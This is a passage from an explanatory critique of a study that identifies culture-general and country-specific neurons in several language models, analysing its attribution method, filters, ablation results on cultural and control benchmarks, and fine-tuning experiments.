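Setting u to zero and rearranging gives

P(a) − P(0) ≈ a × P′(a)

The left side is the fall in probability when the neuron is switched off, and the right side is the score.

In an example with invented numbers, a neuron has the value 2 while the model processes the question about British preschool snacks, the probability of "fruit" is 0.70, and the gradient is 0.10. The score is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, so the estimated probability with the neuron off is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If the actual probability with the neuron off is 0.47, the true effect is 0.23 and the score is slightly too low.

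The error can be much larger when the model is almost certain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability follows the curve P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1−2n)). At n = 2, P is 0.993 and the gradient is 0.013, which gives a score of 0.027. Setting the neuron to zero lowers P to 0.731, so the true effect is 0.262, about ten times the score. The score is too low because the curve is nearly flat at n = 2 but much steeper near zero.

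### How good is the straight-line estimate?

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested whether the probability of a right answer changes linearly with a neuron's value. They changed the values of randomly chosen neurons step by step and recorded the probability of the right answer to factual prompts, such as one asking for the capital of Japan. They counted a neuron as linear if its value and the probability had a correlation of at least 0.95 for changes of up to 2 in either direction. About 95% of the sampled neurons in Llama-3.1-8B met this standard, but only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B did.

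Most randomly chosen neurons have tiny effects, though, and a tiny effect is more likely to look like a straight line. CULNIG depends on the estimates for the most influential neurons, where the line may fit worse. It also leads to thousands of neurons being turned off at once. When Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga changed several neurons at once in Llama-2-7B, their predictions became less accurate as the number of neurons grew, although the correlation between predicted and actual effects was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons. They changed each neuron only slightly, by at most 0.5.

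Studies of larger components found bigger errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates with real interventions on attention heads. For the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was 53% of the range of true effects on factual prompts and about 20% on two other tasks. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. The errors came mainly from how later layers respond to a change, which can't be predicted from the shape of the curve at the component itself. These figures don't apply directly to CULNIG, because Zhang and Wang mostly swapped in values from a second text instead of zeros, and a head contains many neurons.

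A common alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between zero and the neuron's actual value. For a single neuron, this approaches the true effect as the number of points grows, but each point requires another calculation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares the two approaches on attention heads and whole MLP modules, scoring each by how well the top-ranked parts preserve the model's behaviour. The scores were almost equal on grammar tasks, but on four arithmetic tasks activation times gradient scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. Yamamoto and colleagues didn't try integrated gradients, so it isn't known whether cultural questions are more like the grammar tasks or the arithmetic ones.

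*AtP* (2024) finds that gradient estimates also miss important queries and keys in attention. This happens because, when a model already directs nearly all of a token's attention to one word, a small change to the query or key makes almost no difference, even though setting it to zero might. Queries and keys make up three quarters of the attention neurons in Gemma-3-12B, so CULNIG may underestimate the role of attention.

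Yamamoto and colleagues don't report comparing the scores with the effects of switching off single neurons, which would have taken little compute for a few hundred neurons. If the scores are poor, the list will leave out some important neurons and include others that do little. But they measure the resulting damage by running the model with the chosen neurons set to zero, so that measurement doesn't rely on the estimated scores.

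### From one word to a whole benchmark

A neuron takes a different value at each token, so it has many scores for one question. Yamamoto and colleagues keep only the highest. They took this rule and the formula from *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024). Yang and colleagues were looking for neurons behind prejudiced answers, such as "poor people" when the model is asked who uses drugs and the text gives no way of knowing.

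Taking the maximum picks out the words that matter most, but it ignores tokens where the neuron makes the answer less likely. In an invented example, a neuron scores 0.15 at "UK", 0.05 at "preschool", −0.24 at "Answer" and zero at every other token. Its maximum, 0.15, becomes its score for the question. But ablation switches the neuron off at every token, so the estimated effect depends on the sum, −0.04. Because the sum is negative, removing the neuron should make "fruit" slightly more likely.

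The researchers then add up the scores over all questions, giving each question a weight equal to the probability of the correct answer:

total = P₁s₁ + P₂s₂ + … + P_Qs_Q

Yamamoto and colleagues weight a neuron's score on each question by the probability the model gives the right answer, reasoning that confident correct answers contain more reliable information. If a neuron scores 0.15 on a question where that probability is 0.70, and 0.05 on one where it is 0.30, its total is (0.15 × 0.70) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.12.

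The weighting does less than they intended, because gradients shrink when the model is nearly certain. If L is the log-odds of the correct answer, log[P / (1 − P)], then the gradient of P is P(1 − P) times the gradient of L. Each term in the total is therefore

P²(1 − P) × n × ∂L/∂n

The factor P²(1 − P) is about 0.05 when P is 0.25, peaks at 0.15 when P is two thirds, and falls to 0.01 when P is 0.99. So if a neuron shifts the log-odds equally in both cases, a question that the model almost always gets right counts for less than one it answers at random. The ranking mostly reflects questions on which the model gives the right answer a fairly high probability, but not one close to 1.

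### Subtracting the skills of quiz-taking

Yamamoto and colleagues divide BLEnD by topic. They use questions about food, sport and working life to find neurons, and questions about education, family and holidays to test them. The first group has 261 of the 500 question templates, by Myung and colleagues' count. This split lets them check whether the neurons matter for topics that weren't used to choose them, though both halves cover the same 16 places in the same format. The topics also overlap a little, since the question about preschool snacks is in the half for finding neurons but concerns small children's daily routine as much as food.

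A neuron can score highly on these questions because it helps the model follow the instructions or reply with a letter. To detect this, the researchers made a copy of each item without the question. For the snack item, the model sees only the instructions and the four options. They score the neurons on these items too and subtract the result:

final score = score with the question − score without it

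The subtraction probably doesn't remove all of the quiz skill from the scores. For example, a neuron might only help the model reply with a letter, whichever letter it is. Its contribution to the right letter is proportional to the probability the model gives that letter, and the confidence weighting multiplies the contribution by the same probability again. If that probability is 0.7 with the question and 0.3 without it, the neuron's scores are in the ratio 0.49 to 0.09, so the subtraction removes less than a fifth of its score.

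Deleting the question also deletes its topic. A neuron that helps the model recall that small children eat fruit would score high with the question and low without it, so it could be misclassified as cultural even if it had nothing to do with Britain. Such general knowledge helps less in BLEnD than in an ordinary quiz, because most wrong options are real answers from other countries. A stricter control would keep the question and delete only the mention of the country.

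### Where to cut the list

After the subtraction, Yamamoto and colleagues keep the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons. They chose these cut-offs by switching off increasing shares of Gemma-3-12B's top-ranked neurons and measuring its scores on cultural and control benchmarks. The controls included CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about general knowledge, and QNLI, which tests whether a model can identify if a sentence contains the answer to a question. The cultural scores fell faster than the control scores up to the cut-offs, but beyond them the scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell at about the same rate as those on CommonsenseQA and QNLI.

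The cut-offs partly determine two of the study's findings. Yamamoto and colleagues report that culture-general neurons make up less than 1% of all neurons, but the cut-offs made a higher share impossible. They also report that most of these neurons are in MLP modules. In Gemma, the cut-offs allow about 7,370 MLP neurons and 790 attention neurons, so roughly 90% would come from MLP modules whatever the scores were. The concentration in shallow to middle layers is more informative, because a single ranking covers neurons from all layers.

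The researchers also chose the cut-offs using benchmarks on which they later report results, so Gemma-3-12B's results are somewhat inflated. The other five models are a fairer test because the researchers reused the same cut-offs for them.

### Filtering out country names

Every BLEnD question names a place, so some high-scoring neurons may respond only to a place name such as "UK". To identify these neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues had ChatGPT write a set of reading exercises called CountryRC. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from a company in only one of them and works there over the summer. The model has to choose which of four countries he went to. The answer is always in the passage, so the task requires no cultural knowledge.

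The researchers use 50 exercises, 20 of which mention a second country as a distraction, and fill in the name of each BLEnD country in turn. They score the neurons on half of the exercises and remove from the list any neuron that scores in the top 1%. They use the other half to check what the filter does.

All six models answered every test exercise correctly before ablation. The table shows their accuracy after ablation, with and without the filter. The number of neurons removed is the difference between the number that passed the cut-offs and the final count.

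| Model | Neurons removed by the filter | CountryRC accuracy with filter (%) | CountryRC accuracy without filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | about 70 | 100 | 99.75 |
| Gemma-3-27B | about 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | about 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 710 | 96 | 0 |
| phi-4 | about 340 | 100 | 0.13 |
| Falcon3-10B | about 340 | 99.62 | 98.25 |

Llama and phi-4 can read a simple passage only when the filter is used. Without it they fail completely, so a drop in their cultural scores would have meant very little. The filter hardly changes the other four models' accuracy on the exercises.

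Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the filter removes neurons that respond to country names, but the scores of 0% and 0.13% suggest that it removes something broader. A model that could no longer recognize the countries but could still take the test would score about 25% by guessing. Scores near zero suggest that the models either stopped giving usable answers or consistently chose wrong ones. The exercises are also multiple choice, so the filter probably catches neurons for answering in that format too.

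This would make the filter more useful, since it could remove neurons for quiz skills that the subtraction misses. But it may also remove neurons that belong on the list. A model has to process "UK" before it can retrieve anything about British nurseries, and a neuron involved in this step may also carry information about Britain.

### Neurons for a single country

To find the neurons for one country, the researchers repeat the procedure using only that country's questions. They keep the top 0.3% of all neurons, with no separate limit for attention, and apply the CountryRC filter. They then compare each neuron's score for the country with its scores for all 16 places:

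z = (score for the country − mean score) / standard deviation

Suppose a neuron scores 8 for Mexico, and its scores across the 16 places have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. Its z-score for Mexico is (8 − 2) / 3 = 2. The researchers discard neurons with a z-score below 0.5, a threshold they chose in a preliminary experiment whose results they don't report. In Gemma-3-12B, the number of neurons left ranges from 2,101 for South Korea to 3,041 for the US.

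A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. If a neuron has the same high score for k of the 16 places and the same low score for the others, its z-score for each of the k places is

z = √[(16 − k) / k]

With k = 12, this is 0.58, so a neuron that contributes equally to answers about 12 places can still count as specific to each of them. "Culture-specific" therefore means that a neuron contributes more than average to answers about a country, though it may also contribute to answers about others. The filter can also let through neurons that support the task itself. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that Llama's "Indonesian" neurons do this, because switching them off lowered the BLEnD scores for every country examined.

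### Changing the steps

The researchers changed several parts of the method for finding culture-general neurons, one at a time, to test each part. The results below are for Gemma-3-12B, and the BLEnD column covers only the three topics they held back for testing.

| Neurons switched off | Number | BLEnD (%) | CulturalBench (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | QNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.4 |
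| Standard method | 8,087 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| No subtraction | 6,494 | 39.7 | 61.6 | 70.1 | 67.5 |
| MLP cut-off of 2% | 15,426 | 36.4 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 68.7 |
| MLP cut-off of 3% | 22,770 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 65.2 |
| Attention cut-off of 0.6% | 9,652 | 37.5 | 61.0 | 74.9 | 73.4 |
| Average over tokens | 8,151 | 59.5 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| Weights times gradient | 8,151 | 56.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
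| Chosen with NormAd | 7,989 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 73.4 |

The subtraction helps. Without it, the damage to the cultural benchmarks is about the same, but CommonsenseQA falls by 9.6 points instead of 4.6 and QNLI by 7.9 instead of 2.6. Skipping the subtraction also makes the list shorter, because the CountryRC filter then removes about 1,660 neurons instead of 70. This is further evidence that the filter removes more than the neurons that respond to country names.

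Raising the attention cut-off has almost no effect. Raising the MLP cut-off to 2% lowers scores by another 4.5 points on CulturalBench, 4.1 on QNLI and 3.1 on CommonsenseQA. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the added neurons have no specifically cultural role. That is roughly right, but CulturalBench still falls slightly more than the controls, so there is no sharp boundary at 1%.

Using the maximum score over tokens matters far more. When the researchers averaged the scores instead, they selected about as many neurons, but switching them off lowered the BLEnD score by 4.7 points rather than 26.3. These neurons were mainly in the very shallow and very deep MLP layers.

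This is surprising because the average should be the better guide. It is the sum of the scores divided by the number of tokens, and that sum is the straight-line estimate of what ablation does. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that averaging blurs the signal because many tokens carry no cultural information. Another possibility is that large positive and negative scores nearly cancel in the sum, so small errors in the estimate determine what is left. Either way, the derivation doesn't support using the maximum, so the case for it rests on its results. The researchers adopted the rule from Yang and colleagues, which makes it less likely that they chose it just for its large effect.

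Their other alternative, multiplying a neuron's weights by the gradient, isn't really a separate check. A neuron's value at token i is w · xᵢ, where w is its list of weights and xᵢ is the input at that token. It follows that

w · ∂P/∂w = Σᵢ nᵢ × ∂P/∂nᵢ

This is again the sum of the scores over tokens, so it should give similar results to the average, as it did.

Finally, the researchers selected neurons with half of NormAd's etiquette stories instead of BLEnD. This time the control items kept the story and left the country blank, which is the stricter kind of control. Switching off these neurons also lowered BLEnD scores, though by less than switching off the neurons found with the standard method. Only 1,347 neurons were on both lists, about 17% of each. Chance alone would produce an overlap of fewer than 80, so the lists clearly have something in common, but most of the neurons called culture-general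 depend on which benchmark the researchers use to select them. Part of the disagreement may be noise. Selecting neurons separately with two random halves of BLEnD would show how much overlap to expect from the same material, but Yamamoto and colleagues report no such comparison.

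## What happens to each benchmark when those neurons are switched off?

Yamamoto and colleagues set the culture-general neurons to zero in each of their six models and reran the four cultural benchmarks. They also ran three control benchmarks: CommonsenseQA (general knowledge), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing). They worded the instructions four different ways for every benchmark except BLEnD, so no single wording can account for those results.

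Switching off thousands of neurons anywhere in a model might lower its scores, so for comparison the researchers also switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons, ten times per model. The table gives the scores before and after they switched off the culture-general neurons. A dagger marks a fall that was significantly larger than the fall from random neurons.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
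|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance rate | 25 | 25 | 33.3 | 49.9 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.2 → 37.9† | 78.1 → 62.0† | 58.5 → 52.0† | 64.1 → 58.5† | 79.7 → 75.1† | 75.4 → 72.8 | 78.0 → 78.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4 → 40.0† | 81.3 → 69.8 | 58.8 → 52.3† | 64.5 → 61.0 | 80.9 → 79.3 | 91.4 → 90.8 | 78.3 → 78.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 → 35.8† | 76.9 → 57.1† | 56.9 → 49.0† | 65.2 → 60.7† | 81.8 → 75.2† | 71.3 → 76.2 | 79.9 → 78.7† |
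| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 → 32.2† | 70.5 → 36.9† | 47.7 → 37.7† | 64.1 → 51.7† | 76.7 → 52.0† | 64.4 → 48.6 | 73.9 → 69.4 |
| phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1† | 78.3 → 57.7† | 59.7 → 51.8 | 65.0 → 66.5 | 80.4 → 70.6† | 89.2 → 85.8 | 78.6 → 77.0 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 → 35.5† | 71.7 → 56.8† | 55.3 → 48.8† | 58.0 → 59.2 | 79.7 → 71.9† | 74.6 → 70.3 | 78.6 → 78.4 |

Switching off those neurons significantly lowered scores on BLEnD in all six models, on CulturalBench and NormAd in five each, and on WorldValuesBench in three. But scores on CommonsenseQA, which is supposed to be a control, also fell significantly in five models. MRPC scores fell significantly only in Qwen, by about one point, and QNLI scores didn't fall significantly in any model.

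In their conference summary, Yamamoto and colleagues call the effect on general benchmarks "negligible" and give scores only for Gemma-3-12B, which lost 4.6 points on CommonsenseQA. Qwen, Falcon3 and phi-4 lost 6.5 to 9.8 points, and Llama lost 24.8.

### How much of each ability is lost?

Falls in points are hard to compare across tests. Gemma-3-12B starts only 14 points above the chance rate on WorldValuesBench, so it can't lose 26 points there as it does on BLEnD without doing far worse than random guessing. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance performance that the model loses:

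share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance rate)

For Gemma-3-12B on BLEnD, this is (64.2 − 37.9) / (64.2 − 25), or 67%.

| Share of above-chance performance lost (%) | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 30 | 26 | 39 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 | 38 | 33 | 29 | 11 |
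| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 74 | 70 | 87 | 44 |
| phi-4 | 74 | 39 | 30 | −10 | 16 |
| Falcon3-10B | 68 | 32 | 30 | −14 | 13 |

The contrast between CulturalBench and CommonsenseQA is the best evidence that the neurons have something to do with culture. Both tests have the model pick a letter, and Gemma-3-12B starts with almost the same score on each (78.1 and 79.7). With the neurons switched off, it loses 30% of its above-chance performance on CulturalBench and 8% on CommonsenseQA. If the neurons only helped with multiple choice, the two scores should have fallen by similar amounts.

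Models still lose much less on CulturalBench than on BLEnD, although both ask about customs and everyday facts. Part of the difference comes from clues in CulturalBench's options. Chiu and colleagues scored 40.4% by picking the option most similar to the country's name, and a model that has lost its knowledge can perhaps still do this. With a baseline of 40.4% instead of 25%, Gemma-3-12B's loss on CulturalBench rises from 30% to 43%.

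Some of the remaining 24-point gap probably reflects how the researchers chose the neurons. They used other BLEnD questions, which have the same layout and require the answer in JSON, a data format used by programmers, whereas CulturalBench requires only a letter. Neurons that help with BLEnD's layout could therefore have passed the filters, and switching them off would lower scores only on BLEnD.

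The missing daggers for MRPC and QNLI are less reassuring than they look. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC mean the same thing, so a model that always answered yes would score about 67. Most of these models score 78 to 80, so they have little room to fall before reaching that level. QNLI scores are noisy. Gemma-3-12B's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across the ten random draws, so the test could easily miss a loss of three or four points, such as those in phi-4 and Falcon3. Qwen's score rose by 4.9 points.

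### Is CommonsenseQA partly a cultural test?

Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that scores on CommonsenseQA fall because some of its questions are about culture. They cite a question about which island country ferrets are popular in, where the answer is Great Britain.

Two manual checks allow a rough test of this. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built the questions in *CommonsenseQA*, such as what audiences clap for, from a database of everyday concepts. They examined 100 of the questions and found that 15% relied on a social convention. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) examined another 100 and found that about 27% (give or take nine points) relied on knowledge that people usually get from reference works rather than experience. That category includes law and science as well as customs.

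If switching off the neurons affected only the 27% of questions, Gemma-3-12B would have to lose 17 points on them to produce its overall fall of 4.6 points. This is close to its loss on CulturalBench, so the explanation could hold if most of the reference facts were cultural. For phi-4, the required loss is 36 points, well above the 21 it lost on CulturalBench.

The explanation fails for Llama. Even if the two categories didn't overlap and every question in both were cultural, making 42% of the test cultural, Llama would have to lose 59 points on those questions. If it started at its usual 77%, it would end at 18%, below the chance rate.

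The researchers make a similar suggestion about QNLI, which includes, for example, a question about the first major city on the Rhine. Such cultural content may well have a small effect, but if any drop in a control score can be attributed to lost cultural knowledge, the controls can't be used to detect general damage. A simple remedy would be to remove the questions that mention a place or a custom and score the rest.

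### Fragile models and unlucky draws

Llama's results look more like general damage than a loss of cultural knowledge. Its QNLI score fell 15.8 points, to slightly below chance. This drop has no dagger because switching off a random 0.65% of Llama's neurons also lowered the score, by 8.7 points on average.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) found a similar result in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They switched off neurons linked to stereotypes and measured how often three models chose a stereotyped answer when the text gave no basis for it. The bias score fell by 85% in Llama, 26% in Olmo-3-7B and 22% in Gemma-3-4B. The researchers suggest that Llama is the most affected by changes to its neurons. Part of Llama's apparent improvement may also come from damage to the model, since picking people at random would give a bias score of about zero.

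Gemma-3-27B's 11.6-point fall on CulturalBench has no dagger, although Falcon3's 14.9-point fall does, because the random draws used for comparison varied so widely. They lowered Gemma's score by only three points on average, but with a standard deviation of 7.1. Nine scores near 81 and one near 58 would produce figures like these. A similar calculation for QNLI gives nine scores near 91 and one near 60. So one of the ten random sets probably included one or two neurons essential to the model.

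Yamamoto and colleagues require the fall to be significant against both the average draw and a single randomly chosen draw. One bad draw in ten is enough to fail the single-draw test at the 5% level, so the missing dagger is weak evidence that the neurons don't matter for CulturalBench in this model. It also shows how much damage a few unlucky choices of neurons can do, which is a reason to look at small groups within the 14,273 neurons on this model's list.

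### Etiquette and values

All six models did worse on NormAd after the ablation. Excluding Llama, the models lost 25% to 33% of their above-chance performance. This supports the idea that the neurons matter for more than quiz facts, because the researchers had selected them without using stories about manners.

This form of the test has two faults, though. First, as *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* found, a prompt that names only the country leaves out the rule that the neutral items depend on. Second, one version of the prompt gives the model the country and the story, then adds "do not bring in any outside knowledge". A model that obeyed would have to ignore what it knows about manners in Egypt, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The other three versions contain similar warnings. Some of the fall could come from changes in how a model handles these conflicting instructions.

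On the values test, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen and Llama got significantly worse at predicting a country's most common survey answers, while Phi-4 and Falcon3 improved slightly. Switching off random neurons in Phi-4 lowered its score by 3.2 points, but switching off the culture-general neurons raised it by 1.5, so the improvement isn't just due to Phi-4 tolerating ablation well on this test.

WorldValuesBench can't show much about whether the ablation affects cultural knowledge. Falcon3 starts only eight points above chance, and a model can score well above chance by avoiding the ends of the scale. The prompts also have the model answer with one digit as "a person from" the country. If the ablation changes which digits the model favours, its score can rise or fall without any change in its knowledge of national values.

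Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture a broad representation of cultural understanding. The table gives some support for this on knowledge and etiquette. It supports the claim on values in half the models, and one of those is Llama, whose scores fell on nearly everything.

### Writing the answer instead of choosing it

The researchers also ran BLEnD's short-answer questions on the same three held-out topics, with the questions about each place in a local language.

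Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 51.1% to 42.8% when the culture-general neurons were switched off, but only to 49.1% when random neurons were. The other models also lost more without the culture-general neurons than without random ones, and scores fell across cultures. Neurons that only helped the model choose a letter couldn't produce this result, so Yamamoto and colleagues have good reason to say that the effect extends to other languages and formats.

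But scores fall much less than they do in multiple choice. The table below corrects the multiple-choice scores for blind guessing, using the formula (score − 25) / 75, so both columns estimate the share of answers the model knows.

| Estimated share of answers known (%) | Multiple choice in English | Short answers in local languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 → 17 | 51 → 43 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48 → 20 | 58 → 47 |
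| Qwen3-14B | 55 → 14 | 48 → 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 → 10 | 44 → 21 |
| phi-4 | 52 → 13 | 48 → 36 |
| Falcon3-10B | 44 → 14 | 28 → 23 |

After the ablation, Gemma-3-12B can apparently write an acceptable answer to 43% of the questions but picks the correct answer from a list for only 17%. Recognising an answer is normally easier than producing it, but all six models show the reverse after ablation.

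The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differ and the marking is more lenient for short answers, especially as a model can write up to 512 tokens. But these differences also existed before the ablation, when the two estimates for Gemma-3-12B were almost equal, so they don't easily explain why one then fell by 35 points and the other by eight.

The ablation seems to have blocked one way of using facts about everyday life rather than erased them, because short-answer scores should have fallen far more if the facts were gone. The neurons might matter mainly when a model compares options, or mainly when it reads about a country in English. The contrast with CommonsenseQA suggests that they don't support multiple choice in general, but they could still help a model match a country with one of several listed answers.

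BLEnD includes English versions of all its short-answer questions, so running those would separate the effect of language from that of format. For the UK and the US, the questions are already in English in both formats. If the short-answer scores for these two countries fell as steeply as the multiple-choice scores, language would be a more likely explanation than format.

### Starting from etiquette instead of facts

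The lists of neurons that the researchers identified with BLEnD and with NormAd share only 1,347 neurons. If knowledge and etiquette depend on the same neurons, the choice of benchmark shouldn't matter much. The researchers switched off different parts of the two lists in Gemma-3-12B to see what each part does. The table shows how many points the benchmark scores fell.

| Neurons switched off | Number | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd, held-out half | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA |
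|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found with BLEnD | 8,087 | 26.3 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Found with NormAd | 7,989 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| On both lists | 1,347 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| On the BLEnD list only | 6,740 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| On the NormAd list only | 6,642 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| On either list | 14,729 | 29.5 | 20.9 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 5.9 |

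Switching off the neurons found with BLEnD lowers the NormAd score by 4.7 points, almost as much as switching off those found with NormAd itself (5.7 points). The effect is proportionally smaller in reverse: switching off the neurons found with NormAd lowers the BLEnD score by 16.8 points, compared with 26.3 for those found with BLEnD.

Most of that 16.8-point drop depends on the shared neurons. Switching off only the rest of the NormAd list lowers the BLEnD score by just 2.0 points, although it still lowers the NormAd score by 4.9. So more than 6,000 neurons matter for judging stories about manners but hardly matter for questions about food or holidays.

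Switching off the BLEnD-only neurons still lowers scores on NormAd and WorldValuesBench, so Yamamoto and colleagues infer that the same neurons can encode both knowledge and values. They attribute the weak effect of the NormAd-only neurons to noise, because that search used 5,048 prompts, all about etiquette, compared with 12,701 for BLEnD. But noise would only explain neurons that have no effect, and switching these off lowers one benchmark by 4.9 points and another by 2.0.

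However, these neurons may help the model with NormAd's answer format, in which it replies with 1, 2 or 3, rather than store rules of etiquette. The held-out half is also not fully independent, because stories based on the same page of the Cultural Atlas can be in both halves, although the researchers balanced the labels when they split the stories.

The 1,347 shared neurons are the best candidates for a culture-general group. They make up a sixth of the BLEnD list, but switching off only these neurons does a third of the damage on BLEnD that switching off the whole list does, and it lowers the CommonsenseQA score by only 0.6 points. The effect on NormAd is small, at 1.3 points, given that switching off random neurons lowers Gemma-3-12B's score on the full NormAd set by about one point. The shared neurons therefore seem to carry mostly factual knowledge. Judging a story set in Egypt may draw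 on general facts about Egypt that would also help with a quiz.

On WorldValuesBench, switching off each of the three groups separately lowers the score by 1.5, 1.8 and 1.1 points, a total of 4.4. Switching off all three together lowers it by 9.6 points. The model may have several ways to predict survey answers, so that losing one does little harm. Or its performance may deteriorate faster as the number of switched-off neurons approaches 15,000.

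### Neurons for one country

The researchers then switched off the culture-specific neurons for eight countries, one country at a time: China, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. Each time, they ranked the 16 places in BLEnD by how far their scores fell, with 1 for the largest fall. If the neurons had nothing to do with the country, its average rank would be about 8.5.

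When a country's neurons were switched off, that country's score nearly always had one of the largest falls. Averaged over the six models, the fall ranked 1.0 for China and South Korea, 1.2 for Indonesia, Mexico and the UK, 1.7 for the US, 2.0 for Spain, and 3.5 for Iran, the weakest case. Scores on CulturalBench also fell most for the country whose neurons were switched off. The researchers hadn't used CulturalBench to select the neurons, so this is good evidence that the neurons carry information about particular countries and don't just fit BLEnD's items.

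Switching off one place's neurons also worsened results for related places. When Mexico's neurons were switched off, results for Spain (average rank 3.8) fell more than those for any other place except Mexico. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that related cultures share neurons.

Some places, however, are strongly affected whichever country's neurons are switched off. Spain was also the second most affected place after the ablation of China's neurons, though no obvious history links the two countries. Ethiopia was always among the least affected, perhaps because the models contain little knowledge of it for ablation to remove. A fair test compares a place's rank after the ablation of one country's neurons with its usual rank after the ablation of other countries' neurons.

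| Neurons switched off | Place tested | Average rank | Its usual rank with other countries' neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | West Java | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| South Korea | North Korea | 6.5 | 11.7 |
| Spain | Mexico | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Mexico | Spain | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| UK | US | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| US | UK | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| China | Spain | 3.7 | 6.1 |

A place's usual rank leaves out its own neurons, if it has any. Most of the expected links remain, and North Korea's becomes clearer, because the country ranks 6.5 but normally comes twelfth. But the link between China and Spain is as strong as the one between Mexico and Spain, so history and geography explain only some of the pattern.

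Such links also arise because most of BLEnD's wrong options come from other countries. A model that has lost information about what people eat in China can't rule out a Chinese answer to a question about Spain. The method also allows overlap, because a neuron need only contribute somewhat more than average to answers about a country to count as specific to it.

The averages for whole regions are less convincing. With Indonesia's neurons switched off, the other Asian places had an average rank of 8.97 and the non-Asian ones 9.00. West Java, which is part of Indonesia, fell sharply, but the rest of Asia was no more affected than anywhere else. This isn't surprising, since "Asia" here stretches from Azerbaijan to North Korea.

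On NormAd, the target country didn't stand out. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that different neurons might represent etiquette and values, but this fits poorly with what they infer from the exchange between BLEnD and NormAd. The test's small size may be a better explanation. NormAd has about 35 stories per country, so each story is worth almost three points, and switching off the culture-general neurons lowered Gemma-3-12B's score by only 6.5 points across the whole benchmark. The researchers could easily miss an effect of that size when they look at one country at a time.

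### When does a single neuron help?

To see what the neurons respond to, the researchers took the highest-scoring, middle and lowest-scoring neurons on the culture-general list for Gemma-3-12B. They plotted each neuron's attribution score on every BLEnD question for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.5.

Each neuron had a positive score on only 20–30% of the questions, and the questions where it helped most came from many topics and countries. This fits neither of the two possibilities Yamamoto and colleagues were comparing. A neuron that signaled to the rest of the model that culture was relevant should help on most questions, while one that dealt with a single topic, such as food, should help mainly on that topic. They conclude that the neurons encode knowledge-level concepts of various kinds.

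This is plausible, but three neurons are a tiny sample of 8,087. The neurons might instead make the model more likely to choose a particular answer letter. Each of the four letters is correct about a quarter of the time, so a neuron that made the model more likely to answer B would help on roughly 25% of the questions, whatever their topic or country. The researchers coloured their plots by topic and by country, and colouring them by the correct letter would show whether this explanation is right. One reason to doubt it is that the middle neuron is in the 15th of the model's 48 layers, and the choice of letter would normally be made in a later layer.

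The letter theory doesn't explain the culture-specific neurons. The top neuron for Iran scored high on questions about Iran and Azerbaijan, and the top neuron for South Korea scored high on questions about both Koreas. But the Iran neuron had a positive score on only 38% of the questions about Iran, so it can't be a general signal that a question is about Iran. It more likely responds to something that comes up in some questions about each country.

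### Does training damage the same parts?

If cultural knowledge is concentrated in certain modules, developers could protect it by training other parts of the model. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training Gemma-3-12B on QNLI or MRPC while updating only 10% of its parameters. They updated either the modules with the most culture-general neurons or modules with none.

Both versions improved on their training task at the main learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell when the researchers updated the culture-rich modules but barely changed when they updated the others.

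The choice of modules helped only within a certain range of learning rates. At a third of the main rate, cultural scores hardly moved in either version. At a higher rate, they fell early in the culture-rich version and eventually in the other, and training the culture-rich modules on QNLI no longer improved the QNLI score.

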